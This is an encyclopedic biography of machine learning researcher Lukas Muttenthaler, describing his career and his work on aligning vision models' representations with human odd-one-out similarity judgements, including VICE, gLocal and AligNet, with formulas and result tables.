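# Lukas Muttenthaler: career and research on aligning vision models with human judgements

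## Education, research posts and present role

Lukas Muttenthaler is a machine learning researcher who studies how closely the inner workings of image-recognition networks match the way people organise concepts, and develops methods to bring the two closer. His best-known work is AligNet, a method that further trains existing vision models on human-like judgements of similarity. He was first author of the 2025 *Nature* paper that introduced it. In *When AI “thinks” like us*, a November 2025 press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, his doctoral supervisor, Klaus-Robert Müller, described the work as a bridge between cognitive science and deep learning practice. Muttenthaler now works at Aignostics, a medical AI company, and part-time at the Technical University of Munich.

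A neural network turns every input into a list of numbers, often several hundred, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions. This point is the network's representation of the input. A single number usually means little on its own, but the distances between points are useful because inputs whose points are close together are alike to the network. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026), which Muttenthaler co-wrote, gives an example with photographs of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. One of the paper's models placed the cart nearer to the canoe (both are vehicles), which made the dog the odd one out. People who judged the same three pictures with a photograph of a deer as context chose the canoe as the odd one out.

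Two systems can name every picture correctly and still group the pictures differently. Accuracy scores don't measure this difference, so researchers compare the systems' representations themselves. Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems organise the same things in the same way. Researchers can read the numbers in a network's representations directly, but they have to infer how a person organises things, for instance from which of three pictures the person thinks fits least. Cognitive scientists, neuroscientists and machine learning researchers all make such comparisons, and *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023), which Muttenthaler wrote with Ilia Sucholutsky and 28 others, proposes a common language for them.

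### Vienna and Copenhagen

Muttenthaler came to computer science after two bachelor's degrees in other fields. He studied political science and philosophy at the University of Vienna from 2012 to 2015 and wrote his thesis in political philosophy. He then stayed for a degree in psychology, which he finished in 2018 with a thesis in cognitive psychology. The fullest record of these years, the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences' page *Lukas Muttenthaler, M.Sc*, also lists two junior research posts: student assistant in Vienna's department for basic psychological research and research methods (2016 to 2018), and intern in neuropsychology at LMU Munich (2017).

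In 2018 he moved to the University of Copenhagen for a master's degree in IT and Cognition. He worked mostly on language, including question answering and machine translation, and from 2019 was also a research assistant in the computer science department.

Johannes Bjerva and Isabelle Augenstein advised his master's thesis, *Subjective Question Answering* (2020), and had both helped to build SubjQA, the dataset it relied on. SubjQA pairs questions about opinions with customer reviews from six domains: books, electronics, groceries, films, restaurants and TripAdvisor. A system must predict where the answer starts and ends in the review, or indicate that the review contains no answer, which is the case for many questions. Most earlier datasets of this type asked for facts, including the best known, SQuAD, which uses passages from Wikipedia.

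Muttenthaler tested variants of BERT, a language model that takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new representation of every token using the tokens around it. Training the model simultaneously on side tasks, such as classifying whether a text was subjective or which domain it came from, did not significantly improve its answers, perhaps because one of the side tasks was unsolvable. Adding a recurrent network on top, which processes the tokens in order, forwards and backwards, did help.

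His main interest, though, was what happened inside the model. He found that when BERT answered correctly, the representations of the words in the answer lay close together and apart from the rest of the text, but when it answered wrongly, they were mixed in with the rest. He saw this in the top three layers, for both factual and subjective questions.

Muttenthaler, Augenstein and Bjerva (2020), in *Unsupervised Evaluation for Question Answering with Transformers*, turned the observation into a way of catching errors. Normally someone has to write down the correct answers before anyone can measure how often a question-answering system is right, and for each new kind of text that work starts again. If the representations already differ between right and wrong answers, one might skip it. The procedure has four steps:

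1. Fine-tune DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT with six layers, to answer questions from SQuAD or SubjQA.
2. At each layer, take the representation of every token (768 numbers) and compress the whole set with principal component analysis, which discards the directions in which the points barely vary. The compressed version keeps 95% of the variance.
3. Pick out the tokens of the answer and measure how tightly they cluster. The measure is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of answer tokens. For two vectors u and v, cosine similarity is u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. With T tokens there are T(T − 1)/2 pairs to average over, so the measure needs an answer of at least two tokens.
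4. Feed the average and the standard deviation from each layer, twelve numbers in all, into a small neural network that classifies the answer as right or wrong.

One of the paper's examples shows the signal well. For the question "Are there any reviews on bath options at this hotel?", the model correctly marked "great bathroom". The similarity between the answer tokens rose from 0.29 at the third layer to 0.62 at the fourth and stayed above 0.5 after that. When the model wrongly answered a SQuAD question about the term Eisenhower used for the character of communism, the similarity never exceeded 0.31. A set of simpler checks gave the wrong result in both cases.

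The gap between right and wrong answers was clear at layers five and six across the datasets. At layer four, it was significant on SubjQA, which uses reviews, but disappeared on the test set of SQuAD, which uses Wikipedia. Muttenthaler and colleagues' suggestion that errors begin at layer four is therefore better supported for reviews than for Wikipedia.

They compared their classifier with several baselines. The strongest used surface heuristics: the length of the predicted answer, the words it shared with the question, and one overall similarity between question and answer at the last layer. The scores below are macro F1, which combines precision and recall into one number for each class (right and wrong answers) and averages the two with equal weight, so a classifier that always guesses the more common class scores badly.

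| Method | SQuAD | SubjQA |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the commoner class | 45.65% | 42.11% |
| Surface heuristics | 87.23% | 61.90% |
| Clustering measure alone, simplest form | 49.19% | 69.36% |
| Heuristics plus clustering measure, best version | 88.43% | 76.42% |

The best SQuAD score given in the paper's conclusion is 88.38%. The abstract gives plain accuracy instead, at 91.37% on SQuAD and 80.7% on SubjQA. The best versions also use how common a given degree of clustering was among right answers and among wrong ones in the training data.

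The clustering measure improves on the heuristics by 14.5 points on SubjQA. On SQuAD it adds about one point, and in its simplest form it does little better than guessing. Another version reached 90.46% on SubjQA, but its features depended on knowing in advance whether each answer was right, so that figure is only an upper bound.

The word "unsupervised" in the title is also a slight overstatement. According to the abstract, the method needs no labelled data, but the small classifier was trained on labelled examples, 700 for SQuAD and 475 for SubjQA. Only the test questions need no labels. Each classifier was also tested on questions from the same dataset it was trained on, so it is unclear how well it would do on a new kind of text, the case that motivated the work. The paper's clustering analysis uses the tokens of the true answer, which a system in use would not have, and it is unclear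 whether the classifier's inputs came from the predicted answer instead. These problems do not overturn the basic finding that the representations differ between right and wrong answers.

Muttenthaler's later papers are mostly about images, but the Copenhagen work already used their central method, which is to measure which points lie close together in a network's representation space and compare that geometry with human decisions. In 2020 the comparison was with an annotator's answer to a question, and in the vision work it was with people's sense of which things belong together. A model's choice in an odd-one-out task is calculated in much the same way, by computing the similarity of each pair among three images and choosing the image left out of the most similar pair.

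### Leipzig, Berlin and Google

By the time the question-answering paper came out, Muttenthaler was also affiliated with the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences in Leipzig. He worked there as a research associate from 2020 to 2021 in the Vision and Computational Cognition Group of Martin Hebart, whose team built the THINGS database of object images. He remained a guest researcher until 2024. At the institute he returned to psychology, now using machine learning methods.

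He took his doctorate in Müller's machine learning group at the Technical University of Berlin (TU Berlin) and at BIFOLD, the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data. The Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences dates his doctoral research in Leipzig and Berlin from 2020, but TU Berlin lists him as a PhD student from 2021. The earlier date probably includes the year when he was still employed in Leipzig. Müller was his main supervisor, and Hebart and two Google researchers, Simon Kornblith and Andrew Lampinen, co-supervised.

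Muttenthaler's thesis, *Representational alignment of humans and machines for computer vision* (2025), is dated 4 April 2025. It starts from the observation that networks that match or beat people on many vision tasks still represent the world differently from how people understand it. He graduated summa cum laude, according to BIFOLD's *Researcher Spotlight* (2026).

Muttenthaler worked with Google in two periods, which short biographies tend to combine. The first was a one-year research collaboration between TU Berlin and Google Brain, during which Kornblith advised him. TU Berlin describes this programme as a collaboration with Google DeepMind, presumably because Google Brain merged with DeepMind in 2023. From 2023 to 2025, Muttenthaler was a part-time student researcher at Google DeepMind alongside his doctorate. The Explainable Machine Learning Group's page *Lukas Muttenthaler* lists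 his main advisers there as Kornblith, Lampinen, Thomas Unterthiner and Klaus Greff.

Google also funded the research, including through an $80,000 Research Collabs grant. According to TU Berlin's page, Muttenthaler was "essentially doing his PhD jointly" at the company and the university. His co-authors reflect this arrangement. Kornblith co-wrote both of his 2023 conference papers on networks and human similarity judgements, and Unterthiner worked with Muttenthaler and Müller on a separate project about making classifiers accurate and well calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matches how often they are right.

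### Aignostics and TU Munich

Muttenthaler left Google DeepMind in 2025. In February 2026, BIFOLD described him as a senior machine learning research scientist at Aignostics with a part-time research post at TU Munich. The Aignostics job is full-time. At TU Munich, he is a Senior Researcher in Zeynep Akata's Explainable Machine Learning Group. The April 2026 paper by Born and colleagues lists both affiliations for him, along with TU Berlin and the research centre Helmholtz Munich.

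Aignostics builds AI for pathology, the diagnosis of disease from tissue samples. *Atlas 2* (Alber, Milbich and colleagues, 2026) presents three vision foundation models for pathology, which are large image models that others can reuse for many tasks. The developers trained them on 5.5 million scanned tissue slides from the Charité hospital in Berlin, LMU Munich and the Mayo Clinic in the United States, and report state-of-the-art accuracy, robustness and efficiency across eighty public benchmarks. Muttenthaler is one of 27 authors, so it is hard to tell from the paper what he contributed. Müller is also an author, so Muttenthaler's connection to Berlin evidently continues.

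His Munich work stays closer to basic research. He describes his current topics there as merging models, merging representations, and improving vision models after their main training. *Attentive Multi-Layer Fusion for Vision Transformers* (Ciernik, Morik and colleagues, 2026) appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Akata is a co-author, and Muttenthaler is listed last, a position that usually goes to a senior author in this field. The standard way to adapt a large vision model to a new task with little compute is to leave the model unchanged and train a small classifier on its final representations. Ciernik and colleagues show that the earlier layers also contain useful information, and they train a mechanism that weighs and combines all the layers. Muttenthaler had already studied this question in Copenhagen, where he examined BERT layer by layer to see what information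 each layer held.

In August 2025 he also helped to organise *Representational Alignment (Re^3-Align Collaborative Hackathon)*, a community event at the Cognitive Computational Neuroscience conference. Its organisers started from the premise that researchers have little consensus on which measure of representational similarity to use.

Some institutional pages about Muttenthaler's posts appear to be out of date. BIFOLD's profile page still listed him as a doctoral researcher in June 2026, four months after the institute celebrated his doctorate. TU Berlin's page also lists him as a PhD student and a current student researcher at Google DeepMind, and the Leipzig institute lists him as both "Doctoral researcher" and "Former employee".

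## Measuring how people and networks judge similarity

Most of Muttenthaler's research uses the odd-one-out task to compare how people and networks judge similarity. The task is to pick the image that fits least from a set of three (a triplet), and the choice also shows which two images a person finds most alike. The candelabra is the obvious choice in a set with a cat and a dog, but a knife, a table and a candelabra have no obvious odd one out.

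The task avoids a weakness of rating scales, where one person's "7 out of 10" for similarity may be another person's 5. The third image also gives a context for comparing the other two. Researchers can therefore define the similarity of two images as the probability that people keep them together, averaged over many possible third images.

### The THINGS images and judgements

The images come from THINGS, a database that Hebart, Dickter and colleagues (2019) built because most earlier image sets relied on hand-picked objects. They started from a list of about 40,000 English words rated for concreteness and kept 8,671 concrete nouns. They then removed synonyms, places, and things that nobody can photograph, such as dragons. They asked crowdworkers to name a picture of each of the remaining 3,228 concepts, and dropped those that people rarely named as intended. This left 1,854 concepts with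 26,107 photographs. Muttenthaler did not co-author the database, but he added software and statistical models that build on it.

Hebart and other colleagues later collected 1.46 million odd-one-out judgements from 5,301 crowdworkers. These cover only about 0.14% of all possible triplets, according to the commentary *How the mind sees the world*, so researchers need a model to predict the rest.

No model can match every answer, because people disagree. To measure the disagreement, Hebart's team collected 25 answers for each of 1,000 triplets. A model that always gave the most popular answer would match about 67.2% of individual choices, which is the noise ceiling. Random guessing would score 33.3%, so an odd-one-out accuracy of 50% is about halfway between guessing and the best possible score.

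A formula known as the softmax turns similarities into predicted choices. If S_ij is the similarity of images i and j, the probability that people find i and j the most similar pair, leaving k as the odd one out, is

p(i, j) = exp(S_ij) / [exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk)]

Suppose the three similarities are 2, 0 and 0. Since e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, the first pair has a probability of 7.39 / 9.39, or about 0.79, and each other pair has 0.11. The image outside the first pair is therefore the likely odd one out. If the similarities are 2, 1.8 and 0 instead, the probabilities are about 0.51, 0.42 and 0.07, so people should split mostly between two answers. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) still uses the formula, in work on language models that also process images.

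### THINGSvision

To run the same test on a network, researchers first have to extract its representations. They can easily prepare the images incorrectly, read out the wrong layer or lose track of which numbers belong to which image, especially if they are psychologists or neuroscientists with little programming experience. Muttenthaler and Hebart (2021) wrote the Python toolbox *THINGSvision* to prevent such errors.

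The user chooses a network, a layer and a folder of images. The toolbox converts the images into the form the network needs, runs them through in batches and saves the layer's output with an ordered list of file names. It covers the standard model collections of the time, as well as CORnet, a network modelled on the primate visual system, and CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images paired with text. Users can also load a network with random weights to check how much of its resemblance to people comes from its architecture alone. The toolbox does not automatically work with networks that users design themselves, according to *TorchLens*, a paper on a later, similar package.

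### VICE: from choices to dimensions

Odd-one-out judgements show which things people group together, but not which properties they use to do it. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) introduced SPoSE, a method for finding those properties. It gives every object a list of numbers, one per dimension, and measures the similarity of two objects by the dot product of their lists (the sum of the products of matching numbers). The numbers can't be negative, so dimensions can't cancel each other out, and each number can stand for how much of a property an object has. SPoSE fits the numbers to predict people's choices as well as possible, while a penalty, λ Σ|X_ij|, pushes most of them to nearly zero. Here X_ij is the value of object i on dimension j, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

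*VICE* (Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues, 2022) identifies several problems with this approach. The penalty can shrink large, informative values as well as small ones. SPoSE also uses an arbitrary threshold to decide how many dimensions to keep, and has no rule for when to stop training.

VICE uses the same choices and the same softmax, but it learns a mean μ_ij and a standard deviation σ_ij for every value instead of a single number. It also starts from a different assumption about what the values look like (the prior):

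p(X) = ∏ [π N(X_ij; 0, σ²_spike) + (1 − π) N(X_ij; 0, σ²_slab)]

The product runs over all objects and dimensions, and N is a bell curve centred on zero. The narrow curve, or spike, covers the many cases where a property doesn't apply to an object, while the wide curve, or slab, allows large values where it does. By default, the weight π is 0.5 and the standard deviations are 0.25 for the spike and 1 for the slab.

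Variational inference then searches for the means and standard deviations that minimise

E_q[(1/n)(log q(X) − log p(X)) − (1/n) Σ log p(choice | triplet, X)]

Here q is the distribution that the means and standard deviations define, E_q is an average over q, and n is the number of judgements. The first term penalises distance from the prior, and the second penalises poor predictions of people's choices. The prior matters less as the number of judgements grows. At each training step, the algorithm draws a sample of X from q, sets any negative values to zero, computes the softmax and adjusts the means and standard deviations.

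VICE also uses the uncertainty estimates to choose the number of dimensions. For each dimension, it counts the objects whose value is above zero with at least 95% probability, and drops the dimension if there are five or fewer. Training stops once the number of dimensions has stayed the same for a long time, such as 500 passes through the data. This leaves a short list of dimensions that people can label by looking at the highest-scoring objects.

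Muttenthaler and colleagues compared the two methods on THINGS and on a smaller set of judgements about 36 foods. They trained each method from 20 random starting points and counted a dimension as reproducible if it correlated above 0.8 with its best matches in the other runs.

| | VICE | SPoSE |
|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out accuracy, THINGS | 63.8% | 63.7% |
| Dimensions, THINGS | 44 | 52 |
| Reproducible dimensions, THINGS | 87.0% | 81.3% |
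| Odd-one-out accuracy, foods | 69.3% | 69.8% |
| Dimensions, foods | 5 | 16 |
| Reproducible dimensions, foods | 87.4% | 62.9% |

VICE needs fewer dimensions than SPoSE and finds much the same ones each time, which matters if psychologists want to treat the dimensions as a description of the mind. It predicts people's choices no better than SPoSE when there is plenty of data, but it does better with small samples. With 5% of the THINGS training data, SPoSE did only slightly better than guessing, while VICE did much better. On a third dataset, of adjectives, the differences in the number and reproducibility of dimensions were not statistically significant.

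The paper also derives a bound on how many judgements are enough to guarantee that a model will work on new triplets. With its suggested settings and an error tolerance of 10 percentage points, the bound is n ≥ 50(md ln 5 + ln 1000), where n is the number of judgements, m the number of objects and d the number of dimensions. For 1,854 objects and 44 dimensions, this is about 6.6 million judgements, more than four times as many as THINGS then had. The bound is very cautious, since VICE did well with far fewer.

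A more basic limitation is that VICE assumes everyone shares one mental representation. The THINGS judgements came from crowdworkers in the United States, and Muttenthaler and colleagues note that a chef might well sort foods differently from other people. VICE also needs odd-one-out choices as input. In *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) instead present a method that works from any table of pairwise similarities, including tables computed from brain recordings.

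### Which networks agree with people

Human judgements and a tool for reading networks let Muttenthaler study what makes a network judge similarity as people do. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022), which appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2023, compares nearly 80 existing networks. The researchers used cosine similarity to find each network's odd one out and counted how often it matched the human choice.

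Scores ranged from about 37% to 54%, compared with the noise ceiling of 67.2%. The table gives examples. ImageNet accuracy is the share of photographs a network classifies correctly on a standard test with 1,000 classes. The last column gives the score after a linear transformation, explained below.

| Network | Training | ImageNet accuracy | Odd-one-out accuracy | After transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
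| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet labels | 75.1% | 37.0% | 51.4% |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet labels | 71.6% | 52.1% | 55.9% |
| NASNet-L | ImageNet labels | 80.8% | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| SimCLR | ImageNet, no labels | 69.7% | 47.3% | 56.4% |
| SwAV | ImageNet, no labels | 74.9% | 42.3% | 51.8% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Images with text | 83.9% | 46.7% | 60.6% |
| ViT-G/14 | About 3 billion labelled images | 89.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |

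Better classifiers were not noticeably more human-like. Across all the networks, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and odd-one-out accuracy was only 0.099. To check whether the triplet format was responsible, Muttenthaler and colleagues built a second odd-one-out task with objective answers, in which two images came from the same broad category and one from another. On that task the correlation with ImageNet accuracy was 0.70, so the weak correlation has to do with human similarity judgements in particular, not the format.

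Making ImageNet models larger did not consistently help either, and architecture had little effect when the training objective (the quantity that training optimises) stayed the same. Changing the objective made a clear difference. Two versions of ResNet-50 classified ImageNet almost equally well (77.9% and 77.6%) but scored 52.8% and 45.8% on the odd-one-out task. Among networks trained without labels, those that learned by pushing different images apart, such as SimCLR, beat those that only pulled versions of the same image together, such as SwAV.

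The effect of training data is harder to see in the raw scores, where CLIP ViT-L/14 does worse than the much older VGG-16, but it becomes clear after a linear transformation. The researchers learned a matrix W and replaced each representation x with Wx, choosing W to maximise the softmax probability of people's choices, with a penalty on large entries. They tested it only on triplets of objects not used to learn W. All the networks trained on images with text, or on the three-billion-image dataset, then scored about 60% to 61.5%, while the ImageNet networks stayed below that.

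The same W also improved the networks' match with two other datasets, in which people had arranged images on a screen so that similar ones were close together. This is good evidence that W captures something about how people judge similarity in general, not just how they do one task. It also suggests that much of the relevant information was already in the networks but was weighted wrongly. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, the paper that introduced AligNet, uses a similar transformation.

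The networks still scored below VICE, which reaches 64%, although VICE has an advantage in this comparison because it can only handle images that appeared in its training judgements. Networks trained on images with text had similar scores, even though their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images. Muttenthaler and colleagues concluded that more data alone was unlikely to close the gap. They tested networks available in 2022 and tried only linear transformations.

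They also used VICE to test which concepts the networks captured. They kept the triplets that VICE predicted correctly and sorted them by the dimension that best explained why two of the objects belonged together. Networks represented food and animals well but sports-related and royal objects poorly, especially if they had been trained only on ImageNet. For sports, the networks trained on larger and more varied data did much better. But the ranking varied by concept, and on vehicles the networks trained on images with text were among the worst before the transformation.

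In general, the dimensions that mattered most to people's choices were the easiest to recover from a network.

### Same choices, different reasons

Odd-one-out accuracy measures how often a network and people agree, but not whether they agree for the same reasons. Mahner, Muttenthaler, Güçlü and Hebart examined this problem in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2025), on which Mahner and Muttenthaler were equal first authors.

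They treated a network as another participant. They computed VGG-16's odd one out for 20 million triplets of THINGS photographs and ran VICE on the results. They also ran VICE on the 4.7 million human judgements available by then. This produced 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people. The overall similarity structures correlated at 0.55, which would normally count as moderate alignment.

Two raters sorted the dimensions from people and from the network into semantic ones (such as food or technology), visual ones (such as round or green) and mixtures, without knowing which came from people. People's dimensions were mostly semantic, whereas many of the network's were visual or mixed. Even dimensions that seemed to match often turned out to differ. For example, some animals scored low on the network's closest counterpart to the human "animal" dimension, while cages and mesh scored high.

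Mahner and colleagues then removed one dimension at a time and measured how much the softmax probability of each choice changed. In a sizeable share of triplets, people and the network picked the same image but relied on different dimensions. Standard ways of inspecting a network had not revealed this difference. Both heat maps of the important parts of an image and artificial images generated to score highly on one dimension had made the network's dimensions look sensible.

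Both raters worked in the same laboratory as the researchers, and VGG-16 is an old network, so Mahner and colleagues ran further checks. A separate analysis using word meanings learned from text supported the raters' labels. The visual bias also appeared in four other networks, though it was smaller in one of them, CLIP. These networks all date from 2021 or earlier, so the result may not hold to the same degree for current models.

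A single alignment score is useful for ranking networks, but it does not show what the agreement is based on. Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2025) make a similar case in *Beyond Scalars*, which breaks down the alignment between vision models concept by concept. Likewise, when training meant to make a network more human-like raises its odd-one-out accuracy, the network may have come to rely on the properties people use, or it may have learned another way to reach the same answers.

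## Training vision models on human judgements

Muttenthaler's comparison of existing networks had shown that a linear transformation can make a network's similarity judgements much more like people's. In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) found that fitting the transformation to human judgements alone made networks worse at other tasks, which left it with little practical value. They developed a version that avoids this problem and presented it at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. AligNet builds on this work.

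### Keeping a network's fine distinctions

Standard training does not directly control how a network arranges broad categories. An ImageNet classifier must separate tabby cats from raccoons, but its objective does not reward it for placing tabbies closer to other cats than to raccoons. Human judgements can supply this information. Most THINGS triplets show three unrelated objects, so people's choices mainly reflect broad categories such as animals and food.

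For the same reason, the judgements contain little information about finer distinctions. Muttenthaler and colleagues first used much the same transformation as in their earlier comparison. With it, one CLIP model reached 60.13% odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS, but only 12.2% of 50,000 ImageNet photographs kept the same nearest neighbour. The model's average accuracy on new categories, learned from five examples each, fell from 67.71% to 47.62%.

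Their solution, the gLocal transform (for "global" and "local"), replaces each representation x with Wx + b. It chooses W and b to minimise

(1 − α) L_global + α L_local + λ‖W − w̄I‖²

L_global is VICE's penalty for poor predictions of people's choices, the average of −log p(choice | triplet). L_local compares each image's neighbourhood before and after the transformation:

L_local = −[1/(m² − m)] Σ s_ij log t_ij

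The sum runs over all pairs of different images in a set of m ImageNet photographs. The term s_ij is a softmax of cosine similarities that measures how close image j is to image i, relative to all the other images, before the transformation, and t_ij is the same measure after it. The loss grows when images that were close together before the transformation are farther apart after it.

In the last term, I is the identity matrix, which leaves a representation unchanged, and w̄ is the average of the diagonal entries of W. The term penalises any change to the representations beyond a uniform rescaling. The weight α balances matching human judgements against preserving the original neighbourhoods, and λ sets the strength of the last term.

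With the gLocal transform, 76.3% of the photographs kept their nearest neighbour. The same CLIP model's odd-one-out accuracy was 60.05%, so preserving the fine structure barely reduced its agreement with human judgements.

Muttenthaler and colleagues then tested the representations on two kinds of task. In few-shot learning, a simple classifier learns from five labelled images per class and then classifies new ones. In anomaly detection, the system has only images of a "normal" class for reference and scores each new image by its distance from the five nearest normal ones. The anomaly detection figures below give the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal image, so guessing would give 50%. All figures are averages over several datasets.

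| CLIP model | Task | Original | Judgements alone | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RN50 | Few-shot | 53.05% | 41.20% | 55.01% |
| RN50 | Anomalies | 89.65% | 90.75% | 91.52% |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI data | Few-shot | 67.71% | 47.62% | 69.91% |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI data | Anomalies | 90.16% | 92.79% | 95.19% |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B data | Few-shot | 71.10% | 50.71% | 72.27% |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B data | Anomalies | 94.79% | 93.09% | 96.65% |

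Few-shot gains averaged only one to two points. Gains were larger when the test images came from different subcategories than the training images. On one anomaly test of this kind, the ViT-L/14 model trained on OpenAI's data improved from 73.69% to 87.11%. On the most fine-grained few-shot datasets, the models trained on LAION data lost half a point to about one point.

The researchers tested whether the human choices mattered by replacing each one with one of the other two images and fitting the transform again. The CLIP models then did slightly worse than with no transform, so reshaping the representations is not enough on its own to produce the benefit.

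Most of gLocal's benefit evidently comes from the penalty on W rather than the local loss. With the penalty but without the local loss, 73.7% of photographs kept their nearest neighbour, and the CLIP models' average few-shot scores were within about 0.6 points of the full method's. AligNet later kept the penalty and dropped the local loss.

The method did not work well for networks trained only on ImageNet. ResNet-50 improved by almost ten points on one few-shot test with broad categories but got worse on the tests with fine-grained categories, and its anomaly-detection score on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.74% to 89.74%. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspected that these networks had never learned some of the concepts people use. A linear transformation cannot add missing concepts because it only reweights and recombines what a representation already contains.

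### How AligNet works

AligNet changes the whole network instead. Muttenthaler initiated and led the project, whose team included researchers from Google DeepMind, TU Berlin, Anthropic and the Max Planck Institutes for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences and for Human Development. Klaus Greff helped lead it and ran experiments, Frieda Born was in charge of collecting the new human judgements, and Andrew Lampinen had a major part in supervising it. An early conference paper by equal first authors Born and Muttenthaler and their colleagues (2024) had already compared people and models at different levels of abstraction.

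The THINGS judgements cover only 1,854 images. Lampinen and Greff (2025) explain in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* that powerful models fine-tuned directly on so few images immediately overfit and forget many of their earlier skills.

The supplement to *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* confirms this with two models and many training settings. Direct fine-tuning nearly always made the models worse at classifying ImageNet photographs from one example per class. Even on THINGS itself, the directly fine-tuned models agreed with people less than the AligNet versions did.

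AligNet therefore uses the human data to train a teacher, which then produces judgements about far more images:

1. Build the teacher. The researchers took SigLIP-So400m, a model trained on images paired with text, froze it and trained a small adapter of the form Wx + b on THINGS. The adapter learned to match three probabilities per triplet, one for each possible pair, which VICE had estimated from the human choices. The teacher's odd-one-out accuracy rose from 44.24% to 61.7%, against a noise ceiling of 66.67%.
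2. Group the images. The teacher computed representations of about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, and a standard clustering algorithm, k-means, sorted them into 500 clusters. This step needs no category labels.
3. Create the judgements. The researchers sampled ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another. The teacher gave every triplet a soft label, meaning a probability for each of the three pairs, which preserves the difference between an obvious choice and a near tie.
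4. Fine-tune other models, called students, to reproduce the soft labels.

The students minimise

(1/B) Σ p log(p/q) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

In this formula, p is the teacher's probability for a pair, q is the student's, and the sum runs over the three pairs in each of B triplets. The first term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. For example, if the teacher's probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student's are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.18. The second term keeps the student's parameters θ close to their starting values θ₀, so that training does not erase what the student has already learned.

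The seven main students were all vision transformers (ViTs), but their earlier training differed. ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L were ImageNet classifiers of increasing size. DINOv1 and DINOv2 had learned from images without labels, CapPa had learned to write captions, and a smaller SigLIP had learned to match images with text.

Fine-tuning moved images of the same kind closer together and images of unrelated categories further apart. In the original ViT-B, images of lizards were close to those of some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. After fine-tuning, they were closer to images of other animals.

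The ImageNet classifiers, which the gLocal transform had mostly failed to help, gained the most from this deeper change. An adapter alone brought ViT-L to 44.40% on THINGS, while AligNet brought it to 60.75%. The SigLIP student reached 61.53% with the adapter, and AligNet added only one percentage point.

### Agreement with people on Levels

THINGS mostly tests broad distinctions, so the researchers collected a new dataset, Levels, from 473 people recruited online. It uses ImageNet photographs in three kinds of triplet. Coarse triplets show three different categories, fine-grained triplets show three images from the same category, and class-boundary triplets show two images from one category and one from another. Five people judged each triplet, and a model's answer counts as correct if it matches the one most of them gave.

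The table shows each student's odd-one-out accuracy before and after AligNet.

| Model | Coarse | Fine-grained | Class-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 40.08% → 67.09% | 51.30% → 58.93% | 92.23% → 93.80% |
| ViT-B | 36.10% → 67.72% | 46.04% → 60.02% | 88.73% → 93.99% |
| ViT-L | 35.45% → 68.60% | 40.75% → 59.51% | 93.67% → 94.24% |
| CapPa | 42.99% → 66.06% | 49.36% → 60.21% | 70.37% → 93.09% |
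| DINOv1 | 52.44% → 65.70% | 62.92% → 62.92% | 90.09% → 94.03% |
| DINOv2 | 57.38% → 68.56% | 57.72% → 62.24% | 89.74% → 93.45% |
| SigLIP | 46.88% → 68.47% | 53.44% → 60.94% | 81.96% → 93.75% |
| Agreement among people | 61.92% | 65.92% | 89.21% |

Every student model scored above the human agreement score on coarse and class-boundary triplets, but the two scores are calculated differently. The human score is how often one person agrees with the majority of the other four, whereas a model only has to match the majority of all five. Suppose four people pick the starfish and one picks the cat. The four each agree with the majority of the others and the fifth does not, so human agreement is 80%, but a model that picks the starfish scores 100%. A model that captures the typical view can therefore exceed the human score without judging similarity better than people do.

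The most quoted figure, a 93.5% improvement on coarse judgements, is the relative gain for ViT-L, whose score rose by about 33 percentage points, from 35.45% to 68.60%. The relative gain is so large partly because ViT-L started barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing. DINOv2 reached almost the same final score, but its relative gain was only 19.5% because it started at 57.38%.

The models improved less on fine-grained judgements, and DINOv1 did not improve on them at all. Any improvement is still surprising, since the human data contained almost no comparisons within a category. On older datasets of similarity ratings, AligNet brought the models closer to people on animals and cars but made no clear difference on fruits, furniture or vegetables, perhaps because THINGS has fewer examples of them.

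The researchers also compared the models' uncertainty with the time people took to answer. They measured uncertainty as the entropy of a model's three probabilities, which is highest when all three are equal. For coarse triplets, the main text of *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* reports correlations with response time of between −0.014 and 0.184 before fine-tuning and between 0.479 and 0.506 afterwards. The supplement puts the later correlations close to 0.4. By either figure, the models became moderately good at predicting which choices people find hard, although Lampinen and Greff call the correlation strong.

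The researchers gave the same test to two general-purpose Google models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.3% on both coarse and fine-grained triplets and 89.9% on class-boundary ones. The seven AligNet models clearly beat it on the coarse and class-boundary triplets, but it beat five of them on the fine-grained ones. Google has since replaced both Gemini models, so these scores are weak evidence of how current ones would do. The method also differed, because the researchers asked Gemini to answer in words but calculated the AligNet models' choices from their representations.

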